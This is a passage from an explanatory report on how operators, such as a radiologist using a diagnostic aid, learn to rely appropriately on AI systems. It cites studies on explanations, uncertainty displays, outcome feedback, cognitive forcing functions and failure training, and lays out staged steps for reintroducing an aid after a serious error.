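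The same arithmetic applies to the radiologist. Suppose her aid marks 20 of 100 scans as uncertain and reads 60% of those correctly. If she would read 80% of them correctly, reading them herself gives four more correct readings than relying on the aid. If those scans are also hard for her and she would read only 55% correctly, it gives one fewer.

#### Confidence displays and explanations in generative AI

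Generative AI can also explain its answers, and whether explanations or probabilities work better seems to depend on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, first gave 27 people difficult visual puzzles. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw an AI's answer. When they then saw an explanation, their accuracy stayed about the same (48.8%), but they became more confident.

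The researchers then compared different kinds of support in groups of 20. They chose puzzles and law-school logic questions so that the AI was right on exactly 60% of them. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected it when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
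| Visual puzzles | Probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions | Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Logic questions | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic questions | AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The differences between the two kinds of support on the visual puzzles could be due to chance, and the explanations and probabilities came from different AI systems. On the logic questions, the AI's explanations were clearly the best support and the only kind that helped people beat the AI's own score of 60%. This may be because readers can check a written argument line by line, while a written description of a visual pattern is harder to check against the picture.

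On the logic questions, people who saw probabilities did worse than if they had accepted all of the AI's answers, because they rejected 45% of the correct ones. Even with the best explanations, they failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

The way a system displays uncertainty can also change whether people look for other evidence. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested marking uncertainty at different levels of detail in a language model's answers. Marking it on individual tokens (words or word fragments) made people agree with the AI more but did not help them detect errors. When it was marked on the relations within an answer, people opened fewer links and did fewer web searches, although they agreed with the AI no more often. They may have treated the uncertainty marks as a substitute for checking.

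A rating from an independent source may work better. Physicians did better when ChatGPT-5.1's advice came with colour-coded accuracy ratings from three other language models. An independent rating can catch an error that the original model made with confidence, but not one that all the models share.

### Feedback on results

Operators can also learn when to rely on a system by finding out whether it was right. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, ran two experiments with 1,511 people in total. Participants predicted how likely couples from a speed-dating event were to want a second date, then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their own. Some learned the real outcome after each couple, and some saw which factors had influenced the AI.

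Feedback made people move further towards the AI's advice, by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations had no reliable effect. But feedback improved accuracy much less, by about 0.16 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.05 in the other, where the improvement could be due to chance.

One reason is that feedback led to more extreme reactions. If someone first predicts 40% and the AI predicts 60%, revising to 80% goes beyond the advice and revising to 30% goes against it. Feedback raised the share of revisions that went beyond the advice from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that went against it from 3.2% to 6.6%. People were especially likely to go against the AI after following advice that turned out worse than their own first prediction.

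A single outcome is a poor basis for judging a system that predicts probabilities. If the system gives couples a 70% chance of a second date and its predictions are accurate, about three in ten will not have one, so one such couple is weak evidence that the system is bad. Summaries of many cases would be less misleading, though Ahn and colleagues did not test them.

Feedback in screening is also incomplete. Doctors usually order a biopsy for a patient whose scan looks suspicious but not for one whose scan looks clear. The radiologist learns about false alarms within weeks but may not learn about a missed tumour for years. A monthly summary of her disagreements with the aid would help her only if the hospital followed up enough of the cleared patients.

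### Making people think first

Some designs slow people down or make them form an opinion before they accept advice. Researchers call these designs cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" have the same purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time, suggested replacements and explained them.

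Buçinca and colleagues compared ordinary designs, which showed the system's suggestion immediately, with three others. In one, people had to click a button to see the suggestion. In another, they answered before seeing it and could then change their answer. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for it to appear. The table gives the results for choosing which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Thinking prompts |
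|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The prompts reduced over-reliance but hardly changed overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so these averages imply that when it was right, people with prompts answered about 67% of questions correctly, compared with about 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. People with prompts caught more of the AI's errors but seem to have lost most of the benefit by using its good advice less. They still did much worse than people with no AI on the questions the AI got wrong.

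Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the aid's uncaught errors are the ones that kill patients, a hospital may accept a few more errors elsewhere. It must also find the time, because a 30-second wait on each of 100 scans would add 50 minutes to a radiologist's day.

People tended to like and trust a design less when it helped them do better on the AI's errors. A hospital that chose the design its staff preferred might therefore pick one that encouraged over-reliance. The prompts also gave more help to people who enjoy effortful thinking than to those who don't. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which studies AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can overload people and make them perform worse.

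Despite these drawbacks, prompts have a better record than most alternatives. In their review, Raees and Papangelis list prompts among the methods that improved reliance, and displays of uncertainty and several kinds of explanation among those that had no effect.

### Practising with failures

Training can let operators experience a failure where it does no harm. The best evidence is the spacecraft experiment by Manzey and colleagues, in which an early failure of the aid made students much less likely to follow its final wrong diagnosis. General teaching about AI errors may not be enough, since flawed advice from ChatGPT still lowered the scores of physicians in Pakistan who had received such teaching.

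A training session usually needs to contain more errors by the decision aid than real work does, or trainees would rarely see one. The extra errors can make them trust the aid too little. Suppose a new radiologist expects the aid to be right on 90% of scans and gives that expectation as much weight as ten past cases. If she practises on ten scans and the aid is wrong on five, the Beta-Bernoulli rule lowers her estimate to 70%, so she would rather read scans alone. Trainers should tell her that they chose the errors deliberately and how often the aid errs in normal use.

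The choice of failures used in training also affects what trainees learn. If every practice error involves a dark image from one scanner, they may learn to check those images and still accept a wrong reading of a clear one. It is unclear how often operators would need to repeat the training.

### Bringing a system back

These methods help operators judge a system, but after a serious error the organisation first has to find out what the system can now do. It should start with the cause of the error, which determines what to test. If the system failed on images from a new scanner, a high score on the vendor's original images doesn't show whether the problem has been fixed.

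The hospital should then retest the aid on its own cases. A random sample of 300 local scans would measure an accuracy of 90% to within about 3.5 percentage points. But if only 1% of patients have cancer, those scans will include about three cancers, far too few to show how often the aid misses cancer. The hospital can add older scans from patients whose diagnosis it knows. It should count misses and false alarms separately, because at that cancer rate an aid that cleared everyone would still be right 99% of the time.

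#### Running it silently

Tests on old scans can't reveal every problem the aid may have with current ones, so the hospital next runs it on new patients without showing staff its output. The radiologists read each scan as usual, and the hospital compares both readings with the eventual diagnosis. This shows how often both are right, only the aid is right, only the radiologist is right, or neither is right, which are the four groups at the start of this section. The hospital can then see whether radiologists should overrule the aid and on which kinds of scan.

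Silent running has drawbacks. If the aid is better than the staff, patients go without its help during the test. The hospital also needs a rule for what to do if the hidden output suggests that a patient has an urgent condition everyone has missed. And the test can't show how people will react once they see the output.

Epic's revision of its sepsis model is a partly documented example of recalibration. Researchers tested the new version at four health systems and found it clearly better than the old one, but each site needed a different alert threshold, which shows why local tests are necessary.

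That study measured the model's accuracy, but not whether nurses who had learned to ignore the old alerts began to respond to the new ones. MetroHealth's trial included the staff's response, but it did not test how to bring back a system that staff had stopped trusting.

#### Returning it by stages

A hospital could start by showing the aid's readings to a few teams, and only after each radiologist has recorded her own. If that goes well, it could add more teams, and later let radiologists see the aid's reading first for the types of scan on which the aid has proved reliable. The hospital should write down the conditions for moving to the next stage or stopping before it sees any results, because managers who want the aid back may otherwise lower the standard to fit the results.

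The conditions have to allow for ordinary errors. A rule to stop at the next mistake would almost certainly end the trial, because an aid that is right 90% of the time has a 0.5% chance of reading 50 scans without an error. Stopping after 17 errors in 100 scans would be more sensible. Under that rule, an aid that was still right on 90% of scans would have about a 2% chance of being stopped, and one whose accuracy had fallen to 75% would have about a 2% chance of being allowed to continue. A separate rule could require a pause after any error of the same kind as the original failure.

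If the hospital chooses the early teams at random, it can also use the staged return to measure how the aid affects people's accuracy. No published trial seems to have followed an aid through all of these stages after a public failure, so the case for the full process rests on reasoning and on evidence about its parts.

#### Sharing the record

Teams that return to the aid at different times will see different errors, so chance may again lead some to use it and others to abandon it. In the example with 20 teams and an aid that was right 95% of the time, nine teams went back to manual work because each judged the aid by its own 30 cases and one serious error. If all 20 had shared their records, they would have had 600 cases with about 30 errors. Under the same rule, every team would have estimated the aid's accuracy at about 95%, even after the serious error, and none would have had reason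 to go back to manual work, which was right 93% of the time.

The record must include the aid's successes, or at least the total number of cases, because a list of errors alone would spread distrust in the same way as stories from the team next door. The record should also separate cases by type. If one team has the new scanner and its aid is right on only 75% of scans, pooling its results with those of 19 other teams would hide the fault from the team that needs to know about it.

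Sharing evidence won't make every team work the same way, because teams also differ in workload, skill and habits. But it would let a manager ask a team that avoids the aid whether its cases are different or it was just unlucky. This only works if staff are willing to report errors, and they may stop reporting them if managers use the record to assign blame.
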